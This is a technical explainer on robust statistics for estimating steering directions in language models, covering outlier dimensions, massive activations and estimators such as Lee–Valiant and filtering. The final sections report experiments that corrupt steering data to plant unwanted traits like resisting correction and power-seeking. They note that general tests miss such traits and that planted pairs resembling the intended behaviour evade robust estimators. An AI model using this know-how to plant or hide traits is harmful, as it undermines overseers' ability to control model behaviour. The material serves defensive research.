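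Median of means divides the examples into $k$ groups, averages each group and takes the coordinate-wise median of the averages. An outlier affects only its own group's average, so the estimate stays bounded as long as fewer than half of the groups contain outliers. Larger groups make each average more precise but leave fewer groups, so the method tolerates fewer outliers.

Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*, propose an estimator with three steps:

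1. Compute a preliminary centre $\kappa$ by applying median of means to part of the data.
2. Set that part aside and drop the $t$ examples farthest from $\kappa$ among all the data.
3. Return $\hat\mu=\kappa+\frac1n\sum_{i\in K}(x_i-\kappa)$, where $K$ is the set of remaining examples.

Since the divisor is still $n$, every example outside $K$ in effect becomes a copy of $\kappa$. In *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, Anderson and Phillips (2025) also test a simpler version that averages only the examples in $K$. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found that the Lee–Valiant estimator was the most consistently effective of those they tried for steering. They describe it as down-weighting distant examples in proportion to their distance, but the published algorithm removes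 a fixed number of them. On the ten paired differences, using half of the pairs for the preliminary centre and dropping one example gives $(2, 0)$.

One can also scale every paired difference to length one before averaging:

$$d_{\text{unit}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{\lVert h_i^+-h_i^-\rVert}.$$

If each difference is scaled to length 1 before averaging, replacing one pair can move the average by at most $2/n$. This scaling helped with the unusually long differences in Gemma 3 27B. In the ten-pair example, the ordinary differences become $(1, 0)$ and the unusual one becomes about $(0.02, 1)$. The average is $(0.90, 0.10)$, which is 6 degrees from the concept axis. Making the extreme value ten times larger would barely change this. But scaling discards information about how strongly each pair shows the concept, and the length of the average no longer gives a natural strength for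 steering.

Limiting each pair's influence does not guarantee a correct direction when ordinary pairs vary a lot. If the ordinary pairs' unit-length differences average to a vector of length $c$, opposing pairs can reverse the estimated direction when they make up more than $c/(1+c)$ of all pairs. For $c=0.3$, this threshold is about 23%.

The table compares the errors, in degrees from the concept axis, when one, two or six of the ten differences are $(2, 100)$ and the others are $(2, 0)$.

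| Estimator | One extreme pair | Two | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 79° | 84° | 88° |
| Trimmed mean, one value at each end | 0° | 81° | 88° |
| Winsorized mean, one value at each end | 0° | 84° | 88° |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0° | 0° | 89° |
| Huber's estimator, cutoff 1 | 3° | 7° | 89° |
| Geometric median | 0° | 0° | 89° |
| Median of means, five groups of two | 0° | 0° | 88–89° |
| Average of unit-length differences | 6° | 14° | 56° |

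Trimming one value at each end fails once there are two extreme pairs. Winsorizing then gives no benefit, because it replaces one value of 100 with another 100. With six extreme pairs, the medians fail too, because the extreme value is now typical.

None of these estimators can correct an error that most examples share. For example, if the desired answer in every multiple-choice pair is "A", the median of the differences will reflect the letter just as the mean does. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes partial contamination, in which some examples are arbitrary and the rest are clean, from full contamination, in which every example may be slightly off.

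### Why many coordinates make the problem harder

Suppose clean activations have 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and 10% of the examples are instead at $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$. These outliers are hard to see because a value of 1 is ordinary on any coordinate, and their distance from the centre, $\sqrt{4096}=64$, is typical of clean examples. In high dimensions, the lengths of such normally distributed vectors concentrate around the square root of the number of coordinates, here with a standard deviation of only about 0.7.

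The mean shifts by 0.1 on every coordinate, a total distance of $0.1\times64=6.4$. The median $b$ of each coordinate has to leave half of all the examples below it. All the outliers lie above it, so

$$0.9\,\Phi(b)=0.5,\qquad b\approx0.14,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An error of 0.14 is small on one coordinate, but over all of them it adds up to $0.14\times64$, or about 8.9. The geometric median is off by about 7.2. Both robust estimates are worse than the mean.

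If a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is bad, errors of order $\varepsilon$ on each of $d$ coordinates can add up to a total error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. The geometric median can have an error of the same order (Diakonikolas and Kane, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, 2019). A distance cutoff doesn't help either, because it must be at least about $\sqrt d$ to keep the clean examples, and this also lets in outliers at that distance (*Robust mean estimation in high dimensions*, University of Washington lecture notes, 2025).

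The two medians do much better than the mean when the outliers are far away. If the outliers in this example were 1,000 times farther from the centre, the mean's error would grow to 6,400, while the medians' errors would stay at 8.9 and 7.2. Massive activations are extreme but affect only a few coordinates. If they were the only contamination, the coordinate-wise median would be wrong by at most about 0.14 standard deviations on each affected coordinate, and the $\sqrt d$ problem would not arise. That problem matters more for groups of mislabelled, off-topic or deliberately planted texts, whose activations can differ slightly from the rest on thousands of coordinates.

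Anderson and Phillips observed the same pattern in simulations, which by default used 500 examples with 500 coordinates each. They placed a tight cluster of outliers as far from the centre as a typical example. The coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean and geometric median did considerably worse than newer methods, and with many outliers they seemed to do worse than the ordinary mean. Median of means did nearly as well as the newer methods when there were fewer outliers. On normally distributed data without outliers, no method noticeably improved on the mean.

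The Tukey median is the point that is most central from every direction. Each plane through a point divides the examples into two sides, and the point's depth is the smallest share of examples on any side. The Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. With enough normal data, its error depends on the share of outliers and not on the number of coordinates. But computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

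### Filtering by variance

Around 2016, researchers found the first algorithms whose errors do not grow with the number of coordinates and whose running times grow only polynomially with it. These still needed too much data and computing time for practical use in high dimensions. Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2017) reduced both requirements in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* and made the algorithms tolerate more outliers. The algorithms use the fact that a small group of examples can shift the mean substantially only by increasing the variance in the direction of the shift.

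If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples shifts the mean by $\Delta$, those examples must lie, on average, about $\Delta/\varepsilon$ from the rest in that direction. They therefore add a variance of at least roughly

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2=\frac{\Delta^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the example with 4,096 coordinates, the outliers are invisible on any single coordinate, but they add about 369 to the variance along $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$, which would be 1 in clean data.

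Filtering uses this in a loop:

1. Compute the mean and covariance, and find the direction with the largest variance.
2. If that variance is no larger than clean data would produce, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, project the examples onto the direction, remove or down-weight those farthest from the middle, and start again.

Liu, Deshmukh and Veeravalli (2020), in *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ0 Minimization*, point out that filtering outliers one direction at a time may remove many good examples when the outliers form two separate clusters. A related method, quantum entropy scoring, scores each example by combining many high-variance directions.

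To filter outliers, a researcher must know how much variance clean data would have. The standard theory assumes that this variance is the same in every direction, or that the researcher knows the covariance and can rescale the data. Activations usually satisfy neither condition. They vary a lot in some directions because the texts differ in topic or style, so a filter that treats high variance as a sign of contamination could remove good examples.

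The theory also requires many more examples than coordinates, on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ for $d$ coordinates and an outlier fraction of $\varepsilon$. With 4,096 coordinates and 10% outliers, that is about 410,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues used 800 training pairs in most of their experiments and 8,068 in a larger test.

Too little data can make a filter fail badly, because sampling noise inflates the largest variance even when the data are clean. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the largest estimated variance is about

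$$\left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 .$$

This is 4 when there are as many examples as coordinates, and about 9 with 1,000 examples and 4,096 coordinates. A common implementation starts removing examples when the variance exceeds $1+3\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, or 1.69 for 10% outliers. It would therefore keep removing good examples from clean data. Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with the expression above plus a safety margin, and measured how far each estimate was from the true mean in 500 dimensions with 10% outliers:

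| Method | 500 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Filtering, standard threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Filtering, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, standard threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |

With 500 examples, even a perfect filter that kept all 450 clean ones would have an error of about $\sqrt{500/450}$, or 1.05. The corrected methods therefore removed nearly all the damage from the outliers but could not remove the sampling error. The simulations used normally distributed data with equal variances. In steering data, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues found that quantum entropy scoring often detected no outliers, which they attribute partly to activations not being normally distributed.

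### When the rare values are the concept

An estimator that discards rare large values will also discard a concept that appears as rare large values. Suppose that in the ten-pair example the second coordinate represents the concept and the first reflects a difference in length between the texts. The correct direction is then $(0, 1)$. The mean difference $(2, 10)$ is 11 degrees off, while the robust estimate $(2, 0)$ is 90 degrees off.

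Medians can miss a difference between classes even when the values that cause it are not very rare. If a coordinate equals 5 in 40% of positive examples and 0 in all other examples, the class means differ by 2, but both medians are 0. Trimming 10% of each class's values at each end before averaging gives a difference of about 1.9.

Diakonikolas and Kane give a theoretical example of the same problem, using a distribution in which only one value ever repeats. That value occurs with probability $\varepsilon$ and is also the mean. With clean data, one can find the mean exactly by waiting for a value to appear twice. But someone who can replace a share $\varepsilon$ of the data can delete every copy of that value, which removes all information about the mean. Robust estimation is therefore impossible without some assumption about the clean data, such as a normal distribution or a limit on the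 variance.

Even with such an assumption, some error is unavoidable. Two distributions that differ only in a share $\varepsilon$ of their values can look identical after contamination, even if rare large values give one of them a higher mean. If the only assumption is that the standard deviation is at most $\sigma$, no estimator can guarantee an error much below $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, however much data there is. To decide whether the large values are errors or part of the concept, a researcher needs other evidence, for example from reading the texts or testing the model.

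Advocates can reply that discarding a few examples costs little compared with the uncertainty already present. Dropping $t$ of $n$ values can shift an average by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{t(n-1)}{n-t}}$$

standard errors. For $t=1$, this is exactly one standard error. In the ten-pair example, the estimated difference on the second coordinate is 10 and its standard error is also 10. If that coordinate does represent the concept, these ten pairs are poor evidence of it, and the researcher needs more data whichever estimator they use.

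The reply is much weaker when the estimator discards a fixed percentage of a large dataset. Suppose the concept appears as a value of 20 on one coordinate in 100 of 1,000 positive examples, and that coordinate is otherwise zero. The average is 2, with a standard error of 0.19, so it is clearly above zero. Trimming 10% of the examples at each end removes all 100 nonzero values and lowers the average to 0, a change of more than ten standard errors. Anderson and Phillips have the Lee–Valiant estimator drop a share of examples equal to the expected share of outliers, 10% by default, so it could remove such a concept too.

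Lee and Valiant prove a stronger version of the reply, in which dropping the farthest examples shifts the mean by only a small fraction of the total sampling error. The result holds when the effective dimension, the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction, is very high. The possible loss in any one direction is then small compared with the noise in all directions together. Even with its least demanding settings, the theorem requires about 28 billion examples and an effective dimension of about 118 million, though they did not try to reduce the constants.

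Massive activations make this condition especially hard to meet. In the earlier LLaMA2-7B calculation, a single direction accounts for about 99% of the total variance, so the effective dimension is about 1.01, even though the activations have 4,096 coordinates.

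## Are outlier dimensions noise, or do they carry the concept?

Leaving out extreme values is a more direct remedy than down-weighting them. Researchers can mask the outlier dimensions by setting their entries in the concept direction to zero, or they can use activations only from tokens where no coordinate is extreme. Both methods work well if the extreme values are unrelated to the concept, but otherwise masking removes part of the concept.

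The size of a coordinate doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a coordinate is normally distributed in both classes with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and its class averages differ by $d_i$. On its own it detects the concept with

$$\text{AUROC}_i=\Phi\!\left(\frac{|d_i|}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_i}\right),$$

with $\Phi$ defined as before. A coordinate with a gap of 100 and a standard deviation of 1,000 has an AUROC of 0.53, close to guessing. One with a gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 reaches 0.92. But a coordinate with a gap of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 500 would also reach 0.92, and masking it because of its size would be a mistake.

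### The case for noise in older models

The view that outlier dimensions are noise comes from research on early transformers, whose results may not hold for current models. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine similarity between pairs of words in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In two late layers of XLNet, one coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average similarity. When they dropped one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the similarities computed from the other 767 explained only about 5% of the variance in the original similarities.

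They then set coordinates to zero one at a time and measured how much the models' word predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated similarity had almost no effect. Their values mostly reflected whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text. But very little computation follows the final layer, so a coordinate could be unimportant there and still matter in earlier layers.

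*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that outlier dimensions are not just noise even in the last layer, where they push predictions towards very common words such as "the" and "and". Ablating them had a large effect on the predictions, while ablating a similar number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%.

Word frequency may also help explain where outlier dimensions come from. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that the values in these coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa correlate with how often a token occurs in the training data. They trained small BERT models from scratch, one on ordinary text and another on text in which they had replaced many common words with rare ones. Disabling the most important outlier dimension lowered accuracy on a reasoning task from 79.6%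 to 66.9% in the model trained on ordinary text, but only from 76.8% to 74.4% in the other. They caution that the altered text also produced a worse model, which may account for part of the difference.

Whether information about word frequency is noise depends on the concept. If positive reviews use common words more often than negative ones do, a coordinate that tracks frequency will differ between the classes. Matched pairs solve this problem only if the swapped words are about equally common.

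### What happens when researchers disable them

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, disabled outlier dimensions in models of the BERT family, which fill in missing words. They set those coordinates to zero in every layer's output by zeroing the corresponding normalization weights. In BERT-base, disabling the two outliers among its 768 coordinates raised the prediction loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling two random coordinates raised it to 2.31. In RoBERTa, disabling outliers raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

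BERT-base also became much worse at tasks it had been fine-tuned for. Its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell by 28 points. But when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the same two coordinates before fine-tuning, performance on the nine tests fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points. The fine-tuned model therefore depended on these two coordinates, even though BERT-base could evidently learn the tasks almost as well from the others.

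*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) clamps the three coordinates with the largest massive activations in models that generate text, fixing each at zero or at its median for the layer, throughout the network. Since the coordinates are small at most tokens, either choice removes the extreme values.

| Model | Clamped coordinates | Loss before | Loss after | Attention on first token before | After |
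|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 138, 378, 447 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 55% | 55% |
| Pythia-410m | 130, 357, 966 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 64% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 788, 1384, 4062 | 3.2 | 14.1 | 68% | 5% |

Clamping three random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18. The loss of 14.1 in Llama-3-8B is higher than the loss of about 11.8 it would have if it gave all of its roughly 128,000 tokens the same probability. In Llama-3-8B, the outlier coordinates also sustain the attention sink at the first token. GPT-2 and Pythia broke down even though the sink survived, so they must need the values for something other than the sink. Li used only eight texts, but the gap between the effects of clamping outlier and random coordinates is too large for the small sample to explain.

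Weakening the extreme token is less harmful than removing its largest values. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues masked coordinates of the first token's input to the attention blocks, starting with those with the largest learned normalization weights. Masking 10% to 70% of the coordinates slightly raised the average score on five tests, from 64.4 to between 64.6 and 64.9. Masking all of them reduced the score to 37.9, but fine-tuning with the mask in place raised it to 62.2.

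Accuracy depended heavily on which coordinates were masked. On a set of science questions, masking the 10% with the largest normalization weights left accuracy at about 87%, while masking the same number with the largest activation values cut it to 29%. Random masking also reduced accuracy, to 58%, so the harm isn't specific to large values.

### Needing a value and encoding a concept

All these experiments test whether a model needs certain values to work, not whether those values encode a concept. A constant can be essential to a computation without containing any information about the text. The earlier experiment by Sun, Chen and colleagues suggests that massive activations in LLaMA2-7B are such constants.

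Suppose a massive activation averages 2,558 in positive reviews and 2,556 in negative ones, with a standard deviation of 141 in each class. Its AUROC is 0.504, so it is almost useless for detecting sentiment. But with 100 unpaired reviews per class, the standard error of the gap between the two averages is about 20, as calculated earlier, so sampling error alone could make this coordinate dominate the mean-difference vector.

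Replacing a value with its average is therefore more informative than setting it to zero, because it keeps the constant that the model relies on while removing any variation that might encode the concept. If the model's behaviour still differs between positive and negative texts, that difference doesn't depend on the removed variation. But general accuracy is a crude measure, since a model could lose the ability to handle one concept without scoring noticeably lower on five question-answering tests.

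Disabling an outlier dimension changes the model, but masking it in a concept direction changes only the researcher's estimate of that direction. Steering or ablating with the masked direction leaves the outlier dimension unchanged. The clamping results therefore don't count against masking. If anything, they support it, because steering or ablating with an unmasked direction may disturb a value the model depends on.

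In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) provide better evidence that outlier dimensions can encode a concept. They fine-tuned eight models on five classification tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews. In each fine-tuned model, they predicted the label by applying a single threshold to the highest-variance coordinate alone. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the full model and of the single coordinate for five of the models.

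| Model | Sentiment, full model | Sentiment, one coordinate | Five-task average, full model | Five-task average, one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 81.9 | 79.7 |
| Pythia-410m | 94.5 | 92.2 | 84.7 | 75.0 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 84.3 | 85.4 | 80.1 |
| BERT | 91.9 | 77.6 | 83.6 | 69.4 |
| RoBERTa | 94.4 | 63.9 | 88.2 | 71.2 |

In GPT-2, a single outlier dimension classified sentiment almost as well as the full model, but in RoBERTa a single one was of little use. Variance is also an unreliable guide to which outlier dimension is informative. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, BERT's highest-variance dimension did about 22% worse than the full model, while the dimension with the fifth-highest variance did less than 1% worse.

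The experiment has two limits as evidence about concept directions. Rudman and colleagues tested the thresholds only after fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict exactly these labels and may have put the information in the outlier dimension. Most researchers estimate concept directions in models that haven't been fine-tuned on their labels. The result also shows that one coordinate can be enough to predict the label, but not that it is necessary. If many other coordinates also separate the classes, masking the outlier dimension would reduce accuracy only slightly.

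For refusal, *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* finds that the largest coordinates of the direction account for most of its effect on behaviour. Masking coordinates just because they are large in the estimated direction is therefore risky. It is safer to mask those that have extreme values across ordinary texts, whatever their size in the direction.

### Dimension 788 in Llama-3.1

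Whether an outlier dimension affects an estimate also depends on the token. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a case from research on how models represent refusal and moral judgments. In Llama-3.1-8B, coordinate 788 held 32% of the residual stream's variance, and it is also one of the three coordinates that Li clamped in Llama-3-8B. It seemed likely to have distorted every direction estimated in the model.

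But the figure of 32% came from content tokens, the words of the user's request. Reblitz-Richardson had estimated the refusal direction at a control token, a marker that the chat format adds at the end of the prompt. At that token, no coordinate accounted for more than 5% of the variance. Standardizing the coordinates should matter a lot if one of them dominates, but it hardly changed Reblitz-Richardson's benchmark for random directions.

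The participation ratio measures how widely the variance is spread. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal axis $i$, it equals

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio (PR) is 1 when all the variance lies along one axis, and equals the number of coordinates when every axis has the same variance. On one set of content activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio was 1.5, and standardizing raised it to 89. The largest share of variance on any axis is at least $1/\text{PR}$, so a ratio of 1.5 means one axis held at least two thirds of the variance.

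Coordinate 788 can't account for this alone if it held only 32% of the variance. Several coordinates probably become extreme together in a nearly fixed ratio, as massive activations do. If so, masking only the most conspicuous coordinate would leave much of the distortion. Qwen2.5-7B shows the same pattern, with 59% of the variance in coordinate 458 and a participation ratio of about 1.0.

The conclusion can also depend on how a researcher corrects for the dominant coordinates. Reblitz-Richardson asked whether the refusal direction lay inside a subspace for moral concepts, using other directions as controls. With standardization, the refusal direction overlapped with the subspace more than the controls did (0.20 against 0.10). With the dominant coordinates removed entirely, it overlapped less than the controls did (0.21 against 0.45–0.55). Reblitz-Richardson recommends choosing a different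 token or text format when the two corrections disagree, because neither can then be trusted.

### Reading one token or averaging over many

The control token avoids the outlier, but it may also contain less of the concept. On a separate sample of 240 texts, Reblitz-Richardson measured participation ratios at the control token and in the request itself:

| Model | Control token | Last content token | Average over content tokens |
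|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 14.7 | 62.8 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 42.4 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3 | 97.3 | 26.7 |

Activations at the control token vary along far fewer directions. In OLMo-3, directions for moral content fitted their own subspace there less well than random directions did, so the test could no longer detect even concepts known to be present in the text. The token was still suitable for studying the decision to refuse. This suggests using the last token for concepts that describe what the model is about to do, and content tokens for concepts that describe the text.

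Averaging lowered the ratio in all three models, most of all in Llama-3.1-8B. Extreme values at a few tokens could cause this, but so could ordinary variation between tokens, which averaging also removes. The ratio of 26.7 is still much higher than the 1.5 from the other set of texts, so the effect of outliers can differ greatly between samples from the same model. Reblitz-Richardson's evidence comes from a single research programme and doesn't include a comparison of steering with directions from different tokens.

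Because massive activations occur at predictable tokens, a researcher who averages over a text can leave out the first token and any delimiters that have them. The affected tokens differ between models, so the researcher first needs to check the largest value at each position. It is best to exclude the same positions or token types from both classes, because excluding individual tokens by their values could introduce a difference between the classes if extreme values are more common in one.

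For last-token reading, a fixed control token at the end of every prompt avoids the earlier problem with final full stops, which have massive activations only in some texts. But massive activations at the first token can still reach later tokens through attention. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), summarizing earlier work, notes that the tokens with massive activations pass on nearly the same vector to every token that attends to them. If this vector is $v$, and the last token gives it an average attention weight of $a_1$ in positive texts and $a_0$ in negative ones, it adds

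$$(a_1-a_0)\,v$$

to the mean difference. The contribution disappears when the weights are equal, which is more plausible for matched pairs than for unrelated texts. Choosing a different token also doesn't help with outlier dimensions that are large at most tokens, such as the ten that met the earlier definition in LLaMA2-7B. For those, the choice is between masking and one of the statistical corrections.

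### How to decide for a given concept

None of these experiments compared a concept direction with and without its outlier dimensions on detection, steering and side effects together. The comparison needs no new methods:

1. Identify the outlier dimensions at the chosen layer and tokens, using texts unrelated to the concept so that the labels can't influence the selection.
2. Estimate the direction from all coordinates, from all except the outlier dimensions, and from the outlier dimensions alone.
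3. Compare the AUROC of the three directions on new texts, including texts of a different kind.
4. Steer with each direction at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on neutral text equally, and compare the change in the target behaviour.

For a probe or a discriminant direction, the outlier coordinates must be masked before fitting, because the weights on the remaining coordinates depend on which ones are removed. Masking random coordinates is a useful control, but masking three out of thousands will rarely change the result. A stricter control masks ordinary coordinates that make up the same share of the direction's squared length as the outliers.

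In the example with ten matched pairs, masking the outlier dimension restores the correct direction. If the extreme value occurs in a tenth of new examples in each class, the outlier dimension alone has an AUROC of 0.5, so in this case it is clearly noise. If the extreme value instead occurred in a tenth of new positive examples and in no negative ones, the AUROC would be 0.55. This is weak separation, but it would be evidence that the extreme value carries some information about the concept.

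Masking an outlier dimension can lower detection even if the dimension doesn't encode the concept. In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, the second had the same average in both classes but helped to cancel noise in the first. Masking it would lower the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.76 if the activations are normally distributed. Steering can distinguish a coordinate that encodes the concept from one that only cancels noise, because pushing along a noise-cancelling coordinate should have little effect on the target behaviour. If masking lowers detection and also weakens steering at equal side effects, and both results repeat on a fresh sample of examples, the outlier dimension probably carries part of the concept and should stay in the direction.

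## How much does an error in the direction change behaviour?

Trimming an average, masking a coordinate or correcting for covariance can turn an estimated direction by tens of degrees. How much that matters depends on how the model responds to the error. Suppose the vector $\beta$ gives the rate at which a small push changes some behaviour score. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activation then changes the score by about

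$$\alpha\,\beta\cdot v=\alpha\,\lVert\beta\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and $\beta$. If $\beta$ lies along the clean direction, an estimate of the right length that is 24 degrees off keeps 91% of the effect, and one that is 60 degrees off keeps half. The 79-degree error in the example with ten matched pairs leaves only 20%.

A larger $\alpha$ is enough to correct for a vector that is too short. It can also restore the intended push when the vector points in the wrong direction, but it enlarges the unwanted component by the same factor.

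### Steering with corrupted examples

Anderson and colleagues deliberately corrupted steering data to measure the damage. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B on six behaviours: coordinating with other AI systems, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive and resisting correction. For each behaviour, they estimated a mean difference from 800 pairs of answers and tested it on 200 other questions. The score was the model's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) for the answer that shows the behaviour, minus its logit for the other answer.

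Up to 40% of the pairs were corrupted in one of three ways. Random corruption replaced both texts with strings of random characters. Mislabelling swapped the positive and negative texts. Coordinated corruption replaced the pair with one for a different behaviour, as someone might do to plant an unwanted trait.

Corrupting 10–20% of the pairs usually did little harm. Random text had only a small effect even at higher shares. Swapping the labels in more than 20% of the pairs clearly weakened steering for most behaviours. Coordinated corruption had the strongest effect because it could both weaken the intended behaviour and encourage the planted one.

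In another test, Anderson and colleagues added artificial outliers to the activations, in a random direction and far enough away to turn the vector by a chosen angle. Steering weakened as the angle grew, but the results varied widely between trials, and a moderate turn sometimes improved the score. This can happen because the clean mean difference is not necessarily the direction that affects the behaviour most. Anderson and colleagues conclude that steering works within a cone of directions around the clean one.

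Other experiments also suggest a wide cone. In the earlier test where Xenos and colleagues used examples mostly from one topic, the uncorrected vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction. It still kept 54% of its steering score, although it was at least 58 degrees from the concept direction if the concept and topic directions are perpendicular.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained Gemma 2 9B to report when someone had added a mean-difference vector to its activations. The trained model also detected 91% of vectors from logistic regression, which were 31 degrees from the mean difference, and 64% of those from ridge regression, which were 46 degrees away. It detected at most 9% of vectors from three methods whose directions were more than 70 degrees away. These rates measure detection, which differs from steering. The angles also show that switching from the mean difference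 to logistic regression can change the vector's direction more than a fair amount of bad data does in the corruption results.

### Errors of length and errors of angle

Let $d$ be the clean mean difference, $o$ the average difference among the corrupted pairs, and $e$ their share. The estimate is

$$v=(1-e)\,d+e\,o .$$

When random text replaces examples, the positive and negative replacements have the same average, so $o=0$ and the vector shrinks to $(1-e)\,d$. When labels are swapped, $o=-d$ and the vector becomes $(1-2e)\,d$, which is zero when half of the labels are wrong and reverses when more than half are. In both cases, the vector stays on the line through $d$, apart from sampling error.

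Coordinated corruption does turn it. If $o$ is as long as $d$ and their cosine similarity is $c$, the angle between $v$ and $d$ satisfies

$$\tan\theta=\frac{e\sqrt{1-c^2}}{(1-e)+ec}.$$

Anderson and colleagues found a cosine of −0.67 between the vector for coordinating with other AIs and the vector for resisting correction. With $e=0.3$, the component along $d$ is $0.7-0.3\times0.67=0.50$ and the perpendicular component is $0.3\times0.74=0.22$, so the estimated direction turns about 24 degrees away from $d$. The table shows the turn and the predicted length as a multiple of the clean length.

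| Corruption | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0.90, 0° | 0.80, 0° | 0.70, 0° | 0.60, 0° |
| Swapped labels | 0.80, 0° | 0.60, 0° | 0.40, 0° | 0.20, 0° |
| Another behaviour, cosine −0.67 | 0.84, 5° | 0.68, 13° | 0.55, 24° | 0.45, 42° |
| Another behaviour, cosine 0.80 | 0.98, 4° | 0.97, 7° | 0.96, 11° | 0.95, 15° |

The measured vectors followed this pattern. Random text and swapped labels shortened the vector but barely changed its cosine similarity with the clean vector. Swapped labels shortened it much more than random text did. Coordinated corruption changed both the vector's length and its cosine similarity with the clean vector.

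Much of the harm from swapped labels therefore comes from the experimental design. Anderson and colleagues tuned the steering strength $\alpha$ on the clean vector and kept it fixed. With 30% of the labels swapped, the vector was 40% as long, so it pushed the model 40% as far. They point out that swapped labels would barely affect steering if $\alpha$ were retuned. In this case, multiplying $\alpha$ by 2.5 restores the original push exactly.

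Retuning works less well when data are scarce, because it also magnifies sampling error. Suppose the differences typically lie three vector lengths from their average. With 800 pairs, the sampling error is then $3/\sqrt{800}$, or about 0.11 vector lengths, which rotates a clean estimate by 6 degrees. Swapping 40% of the labels shrinks the vector to a fifth of its length but leaves the sampling error unchanged, so the rotation grows to 28 degrees, which changing $\alpha$ cannot correct.

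Retuning $\alpha$ does not correct for coordinated corruption, even with unlimited data. In the example with a 24-degree turn, doubling $\alpha$ restores the full push along $d$ but also doubles the perpendicular push to 0.45 vector lengths. The clean vector moves the activation by −0.67 along the direction of the planted behaviour, while the retuned vector moves it by only −0.34, so the corruption has cancelled half of the suppression. In this linear picture, the vector starts to promote the planted behaviour only when the corrupted share exceeds about 40%.

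The models' behaviour did not always match predictions based on the geometry. In Llama-3.2-3B, corrupting the coordination data with examples of resisting correction raised the score for resisting correction. In Mistral and OLMo, the same corruption weakened the intended behaviour but did not raise the score for resisting correction. Anderson and colleagues describe such differences between models as rare.

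A general test of ability would probably not detect a planted trait, because corrupted vectors only slightly changed accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice answers, but the results were broadly similar, though noisier, when a language model judged free text.

### Robust averages on corrupted data

Replacing each class average with the Lee–Valiant estimate, which limits the influence of distant examples, reversed most of the damage from corruption. When the corruption was random text, the results were indistinguishable from those on clean data up to 30% corruption. When labels were swapped, the results came close to the clean ones except at 40%, mainly because the estimate restored the vector's length. The estimate also largely removed the effect of planted examples when the two behaviours had opposing directions, and it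 made results almost no worse on clean data.

The robust estimator was unreliable when the planted behaviour resembled the intended one. Anderson and colleagues corrupted wealth-seeking data with power-seeking examples. The clean vectors for these two behaviours have a cosine similarity of 0.77. The robust estimate was closer to the power-seeking vector than the ordinary mean difference was, apparently because the estimator treated genuine wealth-seeking examples as outliers.

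Distances help to explain this. If $d$ and $o$ have the same length and the cosine between them is $c$, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2-2c}$ times that length. Swapped pairs lie 2 vector lengths from the average of the genuine pairs, and pairs for a behaviour with a cosine of −0.67 lie 1.8 away. At a cosine of 0.77 the distance is only 0.7, so ordinary variation between examples can easily hide the planted pairs. Planted pairs this close also turn the vector less, but an attacker may care more about adding the second behaviour than about weakening the first.

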